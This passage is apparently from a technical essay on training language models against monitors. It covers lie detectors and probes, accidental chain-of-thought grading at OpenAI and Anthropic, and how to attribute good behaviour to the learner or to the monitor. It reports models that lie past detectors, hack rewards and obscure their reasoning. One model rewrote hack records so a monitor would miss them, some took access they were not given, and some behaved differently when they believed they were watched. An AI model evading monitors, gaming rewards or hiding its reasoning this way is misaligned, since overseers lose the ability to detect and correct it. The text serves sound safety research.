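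The first study also used only three runs per set-up, and its runs were shorter, at 200 updates instead of 400, which left less time for hacking to appear. With perfect screening, for example, it found a hacking rate of 0.9%, while in the later study hacking broke out in four of ten runs. If 40% of runs would end in hacking, three runs would all escape it about one time in five, since $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. The first study could therefore easily have missed the problem, though its authors did notice that hacking was slowly rising.

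The judge penalty in the first study protected the model better than the judge's accuracy would suggest. During training, the judge assessed only half of the attempts correctly, but it caught 85–95% of hacks. It also wrongly penalised many honest attempts, and the model learned much less about programming than it did with the probe.

### Lie detectors as training signals

Cundy and Gleave studied the same choice between honesty and evasion in the case of lying. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with an awkward fact in its context. In one example, an executive asks an app's AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the system's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The model can admit this or deny it.

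A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that the detector caught −1 point. The researchers used these values to simulate the preferences of human labellers, and then trained models on the preferences. If the detector has recall $q$ and its misses are random, a lie is worth

$$2(1 - q) - q = 2 - 3q,$$

which is less than the 1 point for the truth as soon as $q$ exceeds one third. The models needed much more than that. With GRPO, a model lied in answer to most questions unless the detector's recall was above roughly 70%. One model trained with a 57% detector lied 93% of the time, while another trained with a 95% detector lied 8% of the time. Between one third and 70%, honesty would have been the better choice against random errors, but training found lies that the detector tended to miss.

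The training algorithm made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of paired answers instead of its own answers. With DPO, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector recall, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score well, but a model trained with DPO sees only one pair per question and has little chance to discover what the detector misses. The drawback is that DPO usually gives somewhat weaker results than GRPO on other tasks.

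The third influence was the strength of the KL term that ties the learner to its starting model. When the detector's recall was about 70%, strengthening the term reduced the rate of lying towards zero, while weakening it below about half its default value led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers. When recall was about 90%, the term mattered much less, because too few undetected lies remained for the model to learn from.

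A weak KL penalty may help explain why Wong and colleagues saw so much evasion. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default of 0.1, though the two coefficients are not strictly comparable because the studies' rewards have different scales. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest reasoning models, since developers have been using ever weaker ones.

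The studies also differ in what the learner can influence. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model, which was not updated during training, so the learner could affect the result only by changing its text. The probe in Wong and colleagues' experiments read the learner's own activations, so the learner could affect the result by changing either its text or its activations. OpenAI's monitor had no access to the learner's actions.

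*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, examines lie detectors in the context of reward hacking. As Wong and colleagues summarise it, training against a probe produced honest models in some cases and evasive ones in others, both when the probe set a penalty and when the training software adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's score. Wong and colleagues disagree on one point, having found that an ordinary penalty is enough to cause a learned shift in activations. They also note that the earlier experiments primed the model to hack, while theirs did not, so the two results may not conflict.

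### Monitors that change with the learner

In all these experiments, the monitor stayed the same while the learner changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen kept updating the monitor. They started with language models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a probe's harmfulness score. They did the same for dishonesty with a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. They adjusted the models' weights directly through the probe, which puts more precise pressure on the activations than a reward penalty does.

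When the probe stayed fixed, its score improved quickly but the model went on giving harmful answers. In other runs, the researchers retrained the probe after every update to the model, using the same 1,500 labelled examples but fresh activations from the current model. Harmful answers then fell substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level. But the models did not usually refuse. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

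The researchers fitted a new probe to the model after training. It separated harmful from harmless text about as well as a probe fitted to the original model, and the same held for honesty. The activations therefore still contained the information that a monitor needs, although an old probe might no longer read it correctly.

This is the most encouraging result for penalties based on activations, but the learner had little incentive to evade the penalty because nothing in the training rewarded a harmful answer. In the coding task, by contrast, a hack was worth 3.5 points. The method also needs labelled examples of the behaviour before training starts. A probe updated on old examples of cheating would keep up with changes in the learner's activations, but it might still miss kinds of cheating absent from those examples.

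## Monitors that shaped training by accident

The researchers in those experiments chose to train on their monitors' scores. Developers of commercial models can do the same by accident, because a reasoning model writes its chain of thought and its answer as one stretch of text. To keep the reasoning from influencing training, the software has to remove it before a grader scores the attempt. A company may use many training environments, each a set of tasks with its own grading code. If the code for one of them skips this step, its grader receives the reasoning too. If a model then writes that it will fake a result, the grader may score the attempt lower, even without instructions to assess the reasoning, and the update makes such sentences less likely.

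OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both disclosed mistakes of this kind in 2026.

### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI found its error by building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and running it on past training runs. In some of those runs, language-model graders had been able to read the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI shared a draft of its account with outside researchers, who assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

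OpenAI first checked whether the reasoning had changed the grader's scores. A grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders without access to it did when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also looked at a score for monitorability, for which its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had introduced a set of tests. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

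In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, for instance to make them sound more confident. The training it tried was not enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

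### What a small effect could do

Redwood Research mostly agrees. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, because a grader that reacted strongly to the reasoning would have given visibly different scores. But the comparison of graders could miss a weak effect, which could still add up over a very long training run.

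The reviewer describes one way this could happen. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The share of all rollouts with a lowered reward would be

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is an arithmetical slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not move.

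Blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts. If so, OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly monitorability degrades. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

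To compare weak pressure with strong pressure, the reviewer assumes that the two scale in proportion. If $\sigma_{\text{CoT}}$ is the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward as a whole, then training on $N$ rollouts should change the reasoning about as much as

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{CoT}}}{\sigma_R} \times N$$

rollouts in which the reasoning alone determines the reward. With a ratio of one in 10,000, a hundred million rollouts would count as 10,000. This is what the simplest policy gradient predicts for small learning rates. It could be too low for GRPO, whose rescaling can make even a slight penalty count in full when the attempts in a group otherwise score the same.

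The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident taught these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. Even then, a monitor could probably catch a harmful action, because the model would likely reveal its intention in its reasoning while attempting it. Losing early evidence that the model was misaligned would be the greater harm. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the misaligned-goal scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer accepts the overall conclusion but adds that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

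### A test that could find it

Part of the problem is sample size. Suppose blind graders disagree with each other on 3% of rollouts, and a grader that reads the reasoning disagrees with them on 4%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 5,300 rollouts for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the figures were 3% and 3.1%, they would need about 460,000.

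Redwood Research asks for a more direct measurement: the average difference between the rewards graders give with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. Averaging over several prompts would reduce the noise from their wording. But if the grader reacts only to rare statements, this average will also be tiny. Researchers could run a targeted test by inserting a statement of a misaligned goal into the reasoning of finished rollouts, leaving the answer unchanged, and checking whether the score falls. A statement that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts would appear only about ten times in a random sample of 10,000, but researchers could insert it into as many rollouts as they wanted.

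That would measure the pressure on the model but not the model's response to it. To measure the response, researchers could start with a model that occasionally states such a goal, train copies with and without letting the grader read the reasoning, and use a held-out monitor to count the statements that remain. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 rollouts from each of two models, and researchers would need several training runs of each kind to account for chance differences between runs. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat its deliberate experiments with properties of this sort, since reinforcement learning may change some features of reasoning much faster than others.

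A comparison run is essential here because reasoning can become less informative for other reasons. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can come to obscure their reasoning even when nothing in training acts against it. The paper also separates two failures that a single monitorability score can mix together. A monitor may fail to extract the information in the reasoning, or it may extract the information and misjudge it. A fall in the score could therefore come from the monitor as well as the model.

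### Anthropic's repeated exposures

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

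Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples from Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training on it. A reader's comment on the piece cites exposure in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller exposure for Opus 4.8.

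Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one of its tests, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error but did not show the same ability, and Mythos Preview is far more capable than Opus 4.6.

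In another test, paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems did not reduce its performance. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding information in its exact wording. It has little bearing on whether the model had learned to omit incriminating thoughts, because a paraphrase would omit them too.

The reader who reported the later exposures adds that the reduction between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 made no significant difference to the models' success at hidden side tasks or their results on a set of monitorability tests. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models differ in many ways besides this error.

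Another commenter doubts that the error amounted to training on the reasoning, because the affected tasks had checkable results and the reward should have depended on whether Claude finished the job, whatever it had been thinking. Others reply that a language model acting as grader would naturally mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's own account partly supports the second view. Anthropic says that the code that received the reasoning included, "in some cases", preference models, which score how good a response is. It does not say how many cases there were or how much they affected the reward.

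Redwood Research is more worried about the process that let the error through three models than about the damage to them. It argues that a person who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have found the bug, provided they knew that the reasoning should not be there. With an error rate of 8%, the chance that 100 independent samples include at least one affected episode is

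$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

The same audit would have had about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected 0.01% of samples. Software could search far more widely by changing only the reasoning in a rollout and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

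Redwood adds that Anthropic does not rely much on readable reasoning for the safety claims in its risk report, so Redwood does not treat these incidents as typical of the care Anthropic takes with more central parts of its safety plan. Anthropic writes that monitoring a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether the model is attempting something harmful. The same bug would be much more serious for a developer that based its safety case on the chain of thought. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI later disclosed an accident of its own.

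### Pressure on answers that reaches the reasoning

A grader that never sees a model's reasoning can still change it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to leave alarming statements out of its answers may also learn to leave them out of its reasoning. Under GRPO, the update also affects the reasoning directly, because every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. A penalty for an alarming answer therefore also makes the reasoning that led to it less likely. If frank reasoning usually comes before bad answers and bland reasoning before acceptable ones, training will favour bland reasoning.

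In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained models against monitors that read only the output and found that the chains of thought could still become less revealing. To stop habits from carrying over through shared weights, they had one model write the reasoning and a separate model write the answer. They also tried applying the output penalty only to the answer's tokens, so that it no longer counted against the reasoning before it. Both remedies are harder to apply when a model does some of its thinking in the answer.

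Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview does this occasionally. When text that resembles reasoning appears in a reply to the user, graders can reward a more agreeable version of it, and the model may then write that way in its private reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this kind of spillover, rather than the accidental grading, is the main reason Claude models appear to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He thinks such pressure mostly makes a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. It probably does less to help the model solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

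A model can also inherit the effects of past training. Anthropic begins training its models on reasoning transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs, and thinks inheritance and spillover could plausibly do more damage than the 1.5% of rollouts in the accident. Hiding the reasoning from every grader would not undo what a new model had learned from an older model's text.

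The KL term, which ties a learner to its starting model, may be another source of pressure. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one, possibly because the starting model would rarely have written out a plan to disobey, so the KL term penalized writing one. Two runs are not enough to establish this explanation. Still, the result complicates Cundy and Gleave's finding that models were more honest with a stronger KL term, since a term that discourages a new bad habit could also discourage the model from admitting to one.

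### Choosing models by what the monitor reports

Developers also use monitors to make decisions about training. They may release whichever checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) a monitor flags least often, or abandon a training method whose models keep failing a test. The monitor's reports then help determine which model developers end up with, even though they are never part of the reward.

MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that discarding models that fail a misalignment test is much safer than penalizing them during training. He imagines a developer with a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trained 1,000 models using random ideas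 from the list, 90 of the 100 aligned models would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries a new idea until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, after an average of between five and six attempts.

MacDermott then supposes that the developer adds a penalty for failing the test. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails is a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that change, so the chance of alignment stays at 10%. He acknowledges that this step is an intuition about training, whereas the 50% follows from the set-up. His conclusion that training on a misalignment detector is "doomed" is too strong as a general rule, because it also depends on evasion always being easy, and training with Cundy and Gleave's detectors produced mostly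 honest models when recall was high enough.

Selection has an advantage because it passes little information from the monitor to the model. A choice among 1,000 checkpoints conveys at most about 10 bits, because $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. A monitor that flags or passes each of a million rollouts can convey up to a million bits, and each one can influence the weights. Selection also picks only among models that already exist, so it cannot produce a new one fitted to what the monitor misses.

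MacDermott recognises that in real development, unlike in his example, developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next. They can overfit to the test as a result, though he considers this problem far smaller than with direct training. Selection also cannot make up for a shortage of good ideas. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

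A commenter on the post objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them works and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps going until a model passes now gets an aligned one only 35% of the time. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first ten fail and the eleventh passes, the chance falls to about 19%, because ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas works. A developer who reported only the successful test would leave out the number of earlier failures, which readers need to interpret the result.

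Checkpoints from a single run are even less like independent attempts. In Jiang and colleagues' run with a word-based monitor, a developer who picked the checkpoint with the fewest flags could have picked one of the most evasive. Selecting models with a monitor keeps its advantage only if the monitor has not already influenced those models.

Fixing environments in response to a monitor falls between selection and training. Anthropic does not train directly on its training-time monitors or alignment audits, but it does act on their results. When monitoring reveals a reward hack, engineers try to find and fix the flaw that let it earn reward. Developers who repeatedly make fixes guided by the same monitor could still learn which changes make its flags disappear.

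In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks so that the training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt at each, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh, because its models never train against this monitor. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a training environment and check the monitor would be doing a slower and much weaker version of the same search.

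To limit this, Anthropic keeps its monitoring and audits apart from the development of fixes. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate test that recreates it and try possible fixes on that test. The data for the fix comes from a third set of situations. After early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless steps during internal use, such as gaining access they had not been given, Anthropic added environments that penalised this behaviour. Anthropic made these environments different from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. They also gave no reward for completing a task, so the model could gain nothing in them by hiding the same behaviour better.

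## Whether good behaviour belongs to the learner or to the monitor

Suppose a developer adds training environments like Anthropic's, and the next version of the model takes no reckless steps under monitoring. The monitor may be stopping those steps, the model may have lost the tendency to take them, or it may never have had that tendency. To find out which, the developer has to answer three questions, each with a different comparison. As before, $B$ is how often the learner misbehaves when nobody intervenes, and $B_{\text{on}}$ is how often its misbehaviour takes effect while the monitor is running. The weights are $\theta_M$ after monitored training and $\theta_0$ after a comparison run.

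| Question | Quantity | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor prevent while it is running? | $B(\theta_M) - B_{\text{on}}(\theta_M)$ | The trained learner with the monitor off and on |
| What disposition remains in the weights when the monitor is gone? | $B(\theta_M)$ | Nothing: test the trained learner with the monitor off |
| What did the interventions during training cause? | $B(\theta_M) - B(\theta_0)$ | The trained learner and a comparison learner, both with the monitor off |

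Whether a learner behaves well without the monitor is a separate question from whether the interventions improved it, and the answers can differ. A learner may behave well without the monitor because it would have turned out well anyway, even though the interventions changed nothing. The interventions may also improve a learner that still behaves badly once the monitor is gone.

### The attribution argument

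Developers who see good behaviour in a monitored run may want to credit the learner. Four premises count against doing so on the evidence of that run alone:

1. While the monitor is running, it and the learner jointly produce the behaviour that people observe.
2. The monitor's interventions changed the rollouts and rewards from which the learner learned.
3. Those interventions depended on the learner's earlier behaviour, which still earlier interventions had shaped.
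4. Developers often measure the result with the same monitor that intervened.

If all four hold, a clean record is to be expected from a well-behaved learner, but also from one that relies on the monitor or evades it.

### Dividing the credit

The people who use a system encounter the learner and the monitor together. The combined record of the two is the one that matters if the monitor will stay in place, as both Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Oh and colleagues assume for their safety filters. But nobody can use that record to predict what will happen when a developer replaces the monitor or a customer runs the model without one.

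We can't divide the credit for good behaviour into fixed shares, because the monitor's contribution depends on the learner it supervises. If a learner tries to misbehave in 60% of rollouts, a monitor that blocks 90% of bad actions prevents misbehaviour in 54% of all rollouts, but that figure falls to 4.5% if the learner tries in only 5%.

### The missing neutral baseline

A more basic objection is that there is no clear reason to single out the monitor, because all training shapes the learner. The grader, the data and the order of the tasks also affect the weights, so there is no untouched learner to serve as a neutral baseline.

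The comparison works without a neutral baseline as long as researchers specify the baseline they are using. A drug trial can compare a new drug with an older one even though diet and upbringing also affect every patient's health. Similarly, a comparison run keeps the other influences on the learner and leaves out the interventions.

The choice of baseline changes the answer, however. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the learner trained with the improved judge was more accurate than one trained without a monitor, but less accurate than one trained without the loophole. A developer deciding whether to add a judge needs the unmonitored baseline, or the loophole-free one if they could repair the reward instead.

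The objection does rule out defining what belongs to the learner as the disposition it would have had if nobody had intervened. Something always shapes the weights, so no such disposition exists. A habit that a monitor helped to create is as much the learner's as any other if it persists without the monitor. Testing for persistence requires only the finished weights, so this part of the problem doesn't depend on a baseline.

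### Interventions that respond to their own effects

Developers can log every rollout, flag and reward, so they might be able to remove the monitor's influence afterwards with statistics. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a patient's treatment changes over time. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* explains that before 2016, doctors started HIV patients on antiretroviral drugs only once their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, so the count and the treatment influenced each other, and both affected the patient's health.

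This loop is called *treatment-confounder feedback*. A confounder is linked to both the treatment and the outcome, which makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. In a training run, the interventions are the treatment and the learner's recent rate of cheating is the confounder. More cheating leads to more penalties, which change how much the learner cheats in later batches.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, shows how badly ordinary statistical methods can fail when there is such a loop. In its invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV, the treatment has no effect on the final health score. Half of the participants, chosen at random, are treated at the start. A month later, 40% of those with a high CD4 count and 80% of those with a low count are treated. People treated both times average 54.7, against 68 for those never treated, so the treatment appears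 to lower the score by 13.3 points.

Correcting for this by comparing only people with the same CD4 count also gives the wrong answer, because the treatment then appears to make outcomes 8 points worse in both groups. This happens because the treatment raises the count. Someone whose count is low despite treatment probably has a more damaged immune system than someone whose count is low without it, so the correction compares sicker treated people with healthier untreated ones. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that holding the count fixed also hides any benefit that earlier treatment produced by raising it.

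Robins introduced a method that avoids both errors, the *g-formula*, in 1986. It averages the scores using the CD4 counts that each course of treatment would produce. In the textbook's trial, 25% of the people untreated at the start have a high count a month later, compared with 50% of those treated at the start. The average scores are then

$$\text{never treated: } 0.25 \times 84 + 0.75 \times 52 = 60$$

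$$\text{always treated: } 0.5 \times 76 + 0.5 \times 44 = 60,$$

which correctly shows no effect.

The same mistake is easy to make with training runs. Suppose an engineer compares two runs, one with penalties for cheating from the start and one without, because both learners cheat in 10% of rollouts after 100 updates. The penalised learner cheats this much despite the penalties, perhaps because its early batches happened to contain more successful hacks. If it later cheats more than the other, the engineer could wrongly conclude that penalties encourage cheating.

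Whether developers could apply the g-formula to their logs depends on the assumptions behind it. *PROTECT-Preterm*, the protocol for a study of probiotics in very premature babies, lists five. Researchers must have measured all the relevant confounders, and the data must include enough cases of each course of treatment. The treatments must be well defined, the statistical models must be correct, and one baby's treatment must not affect another baby's outcome.

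A single training log fails at least two of these conditions. If the software penalises every flagged rollout, the log can't show what happens when flagged cheating goes unpunished. The rollouts also affect one another, because a penalty on one changes the weights that generate all the later ones. Statistically, the whole run therefore counts as one independent observation, even if it contains millions of rollouts.

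### Three learners under one monitor

Three hypothetical learners illustrate the problem with using the same monitor both to intervene and to measure behaviour. The monitor blocks everything it flags and never raises a false alarm.

Learner A misbehaves in 5% of rollouts, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, so it flags 4.5% of all rollouts. Learner B relies on the monitor to block its misbehaviour and still attempts it in 60% of rollouts. The monitor again catches 90% of these cases, so it flags 54% of all rollouts. Learner C misbehaves in 40% of rollouts but has learned to do so in ways that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, so the monitor flags 4% of all rollouts.

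The flag counts make B look terrible and A and C look almost the same, with C slightly better. An engineer might try to correct for missed cases by dividing the flag rate by the monitor's recall. This works for A, because 4.5% divided by 0.9 is 5%. The same recall, measured before training, gives an estimate of 4.4% for C, whose true rate is 40%. The monitor's recall must be measured again on the trained learner, which requires some other way of recognising misbehaviour.

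One such way is to read some of the rollouts that the monitor did not flag. About one in 190 of A's unflagged rollouts contains misbehaviour, compared with three in eight of C's. A person who read ten random unflagged rollouts from each would have a 99% chance of finding misbehaviour by C and a 5% chance of finding any by A. This check takes almost no effort, but it works only if the reader can see what the monitor missed, which may be hard if C's cheating is subtle.

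### The four-cell test

Researchers can answer all three questions together by training one learner with the monitor and another without it, then testing each with the monitor on and off. In the invented example, suppose the learner trained without the monitor misbehaves in 60% of rollouts. It has never trained against the monitor, so the monitor still catches 90% of its misbehaviour. The table shows how often misbehaviour takes effect.

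| | Monitor on during the test | Monitor off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A, trained with the monitor | 0.5% | 5% |
| Learner B, trained with the monitor | 6% | 60% |
| Learner C, trained with the monitor | 36% | 40% |
| Comparison learner, trained without it | 6% | 60% |

The interventions gave A a better disposition than the comparison learner has. B is identical to the comparison learner, so training with the monitor taught it nothing about this behaviour, and all of its apparent safety comes from the monitor.

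With the monitor off, C misbehaves less than the comparison learner, so the interventions seem to have helped. With the monitor on, however, C's misbehaviour takes effect in 36% of rollouts, six times as often as the comparison learner's. Training against the monitor improved the learner somewhat but made the monitor much worse at stopping its misbehaviour. A developer who intends to keep the monitor running would have done better to train without it and switch it on afterwards.

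Testing C with the monitor on and off would also fail to reveal the problem, since 36% and 40% are close. A small difference shows that a learner's behaviour depends little on the monitor, which is true both of a learner that behaves well and of one that evades the monitor.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran tests of this kind on 880 small agents trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some agents trained with a monitor that overrode unsafe actions, and others trained without one. The researchers used ten random seeds for each set-up and tested every agent with the monitor on and off. The table gives the average docking success for agents trained with one of the four types of monitor.

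| Task | Penalty for each override | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A penalty removed dependence on the monitor in the three-dimensional task but only reduced it in the two-dimensional one. On the pendulum, agents succeeded every time with or without the monitor. Even in the worst set-ups, only some agents became dependent, a difference Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the random seed. A withdrawal test on a single agent therefore shows whether that agent depends on the monitor, but little about whether the training method causes dependence.

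The comparison agents that trained without overrides but lost reward for breaking a safety limit were consistently among the best when tested without the monitor. But they had to break the limits during training to learn from the penalties, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with a real spacecraft.

### Separating the influences in practice

Comparison runs are the most direct remedy, but they have to be fair. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe training methods and found that some researchers had given the safe method easier starting positions or tuned its settings more carefully. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton's team removed these differences.

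Researchers also need several monitored and several unmonitored runs. If every unmonitored run ends in reward hacking and no monitored run does, a two-sided exact test with three runs of each kind still gives a 10% probability that a split this clear would arise by chance. With four of each, the probability drops to 3%. If only 60% of unmonitored runs would end in hacking, as on one of Wong and colleagues' easier problem sets, researchers would need about ten runs of each kind even if the monitor prevented hacking completely. That would give them an 83% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

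Developers could afford this many runs for a small model but not for a frontier model, where even four runs of each kind would multiply the cost of training by eight.

Developers can save compute by branching from a checkpoint late in training. Eight branches, four with interventions and four without, take less compute than one full run if each covers only the last tenth of the run. However, the branches share everything that happened before the checkpoint, so they show only the effect of later interventions. If the monitor stopped a hack from taking hold in the first hundred updates, all eight branches would benefit and the comparison would not show that effect. Developers can also make the full comparison with a smaller model, but that model may not discover the same hacks.

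Randomising the interventions would break the feedback loop, because the learner's behaviour would no longer influence the schedule. The software could randomly decide before each block of updates whether the monitor may intervene. But a run with 20 blocks has about a million possible schedules, so a set of random schedules would almost certainly not include one with the monitor always on. Researchers would need to make an assumption about how the effects of the blocks combine. *Causal Inference* gives the example of assuming that only the total amount of treatment matters and not its timing. That would be a poor assumption for reward hacking, since a few early rollouts can decide the outcome. Randomising once per run would avoid the assumption but would again require many runs.

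Randomising within a batch doesn't solve the problem either. If the software exempted a random tenth of flagged rollouts from the penalty, the exempt rollouts would not form a control group, because they would update the same weights as the penalised ones.

Held-out monitors and withdrawal tests take much less compute, since they only require running the finished model. The two tests detect different failures. Turning the monitor off exposes B but not C. A held-out monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour would flag 4% of A's rollouts and 32% of C's, clearly separating the two. If it shared the training monitor's blind spots and caught only 10% of C's misbehaviour, it would flag 4% of rollouts from each model.

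Neither test can show what the interventions caused, because neither includes a comparison learner. That may not matter much when a developer is deciding whether to release a particular model, because the developer mainly needs to know how the model will behave. A withdrawal test measures this directly if it resembles real use. The engineers should freeze the weights first, so that the learner doesn't keep learning during the test, and keep its actions inside a simulation where they can do no harm. If 300 independent rollouts contain no misbehaviour, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 rollouts without misbehaviour.

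### Behaviour that depends on perceived oversight

A withdrawal test can still mislead if the learner responds to signs that it is being monitored. A hypothetical Learner D misbehaves in 5% of rollouts when its input suggests that a monitor is present and in 40% when it doesn't. If engineers switched the monitor off but left a warning about it in the prompt, or a log file in the model's workspace, D would still misbehave in 5% of rollouts, just like A. To tell D from A, the engineers would have to vary the signs of monitoring separately from the monitor.

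If a learner receives reward only when a monitor is visibly present, it earns the same reward for always complying as for complying only when watched, so training may not distinguish between the two. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that such training can strengthen a tendency to comply only when watched, though mostly in models they had first given traits that favoured it.

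There is evidence that ordinary training can make commercial models think more about how people assess them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied *metagaming*, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player might use knowledge that their character doesn't have. A model can metagame without working out whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guess about the oversight may be wrong.

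Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, before any safety training. During this period, the share of responses in alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. In capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

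Even as metagaming increased, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the alignment tests. The model reasoned more about evaluation as training went on when it learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, but not when a low score would block it.

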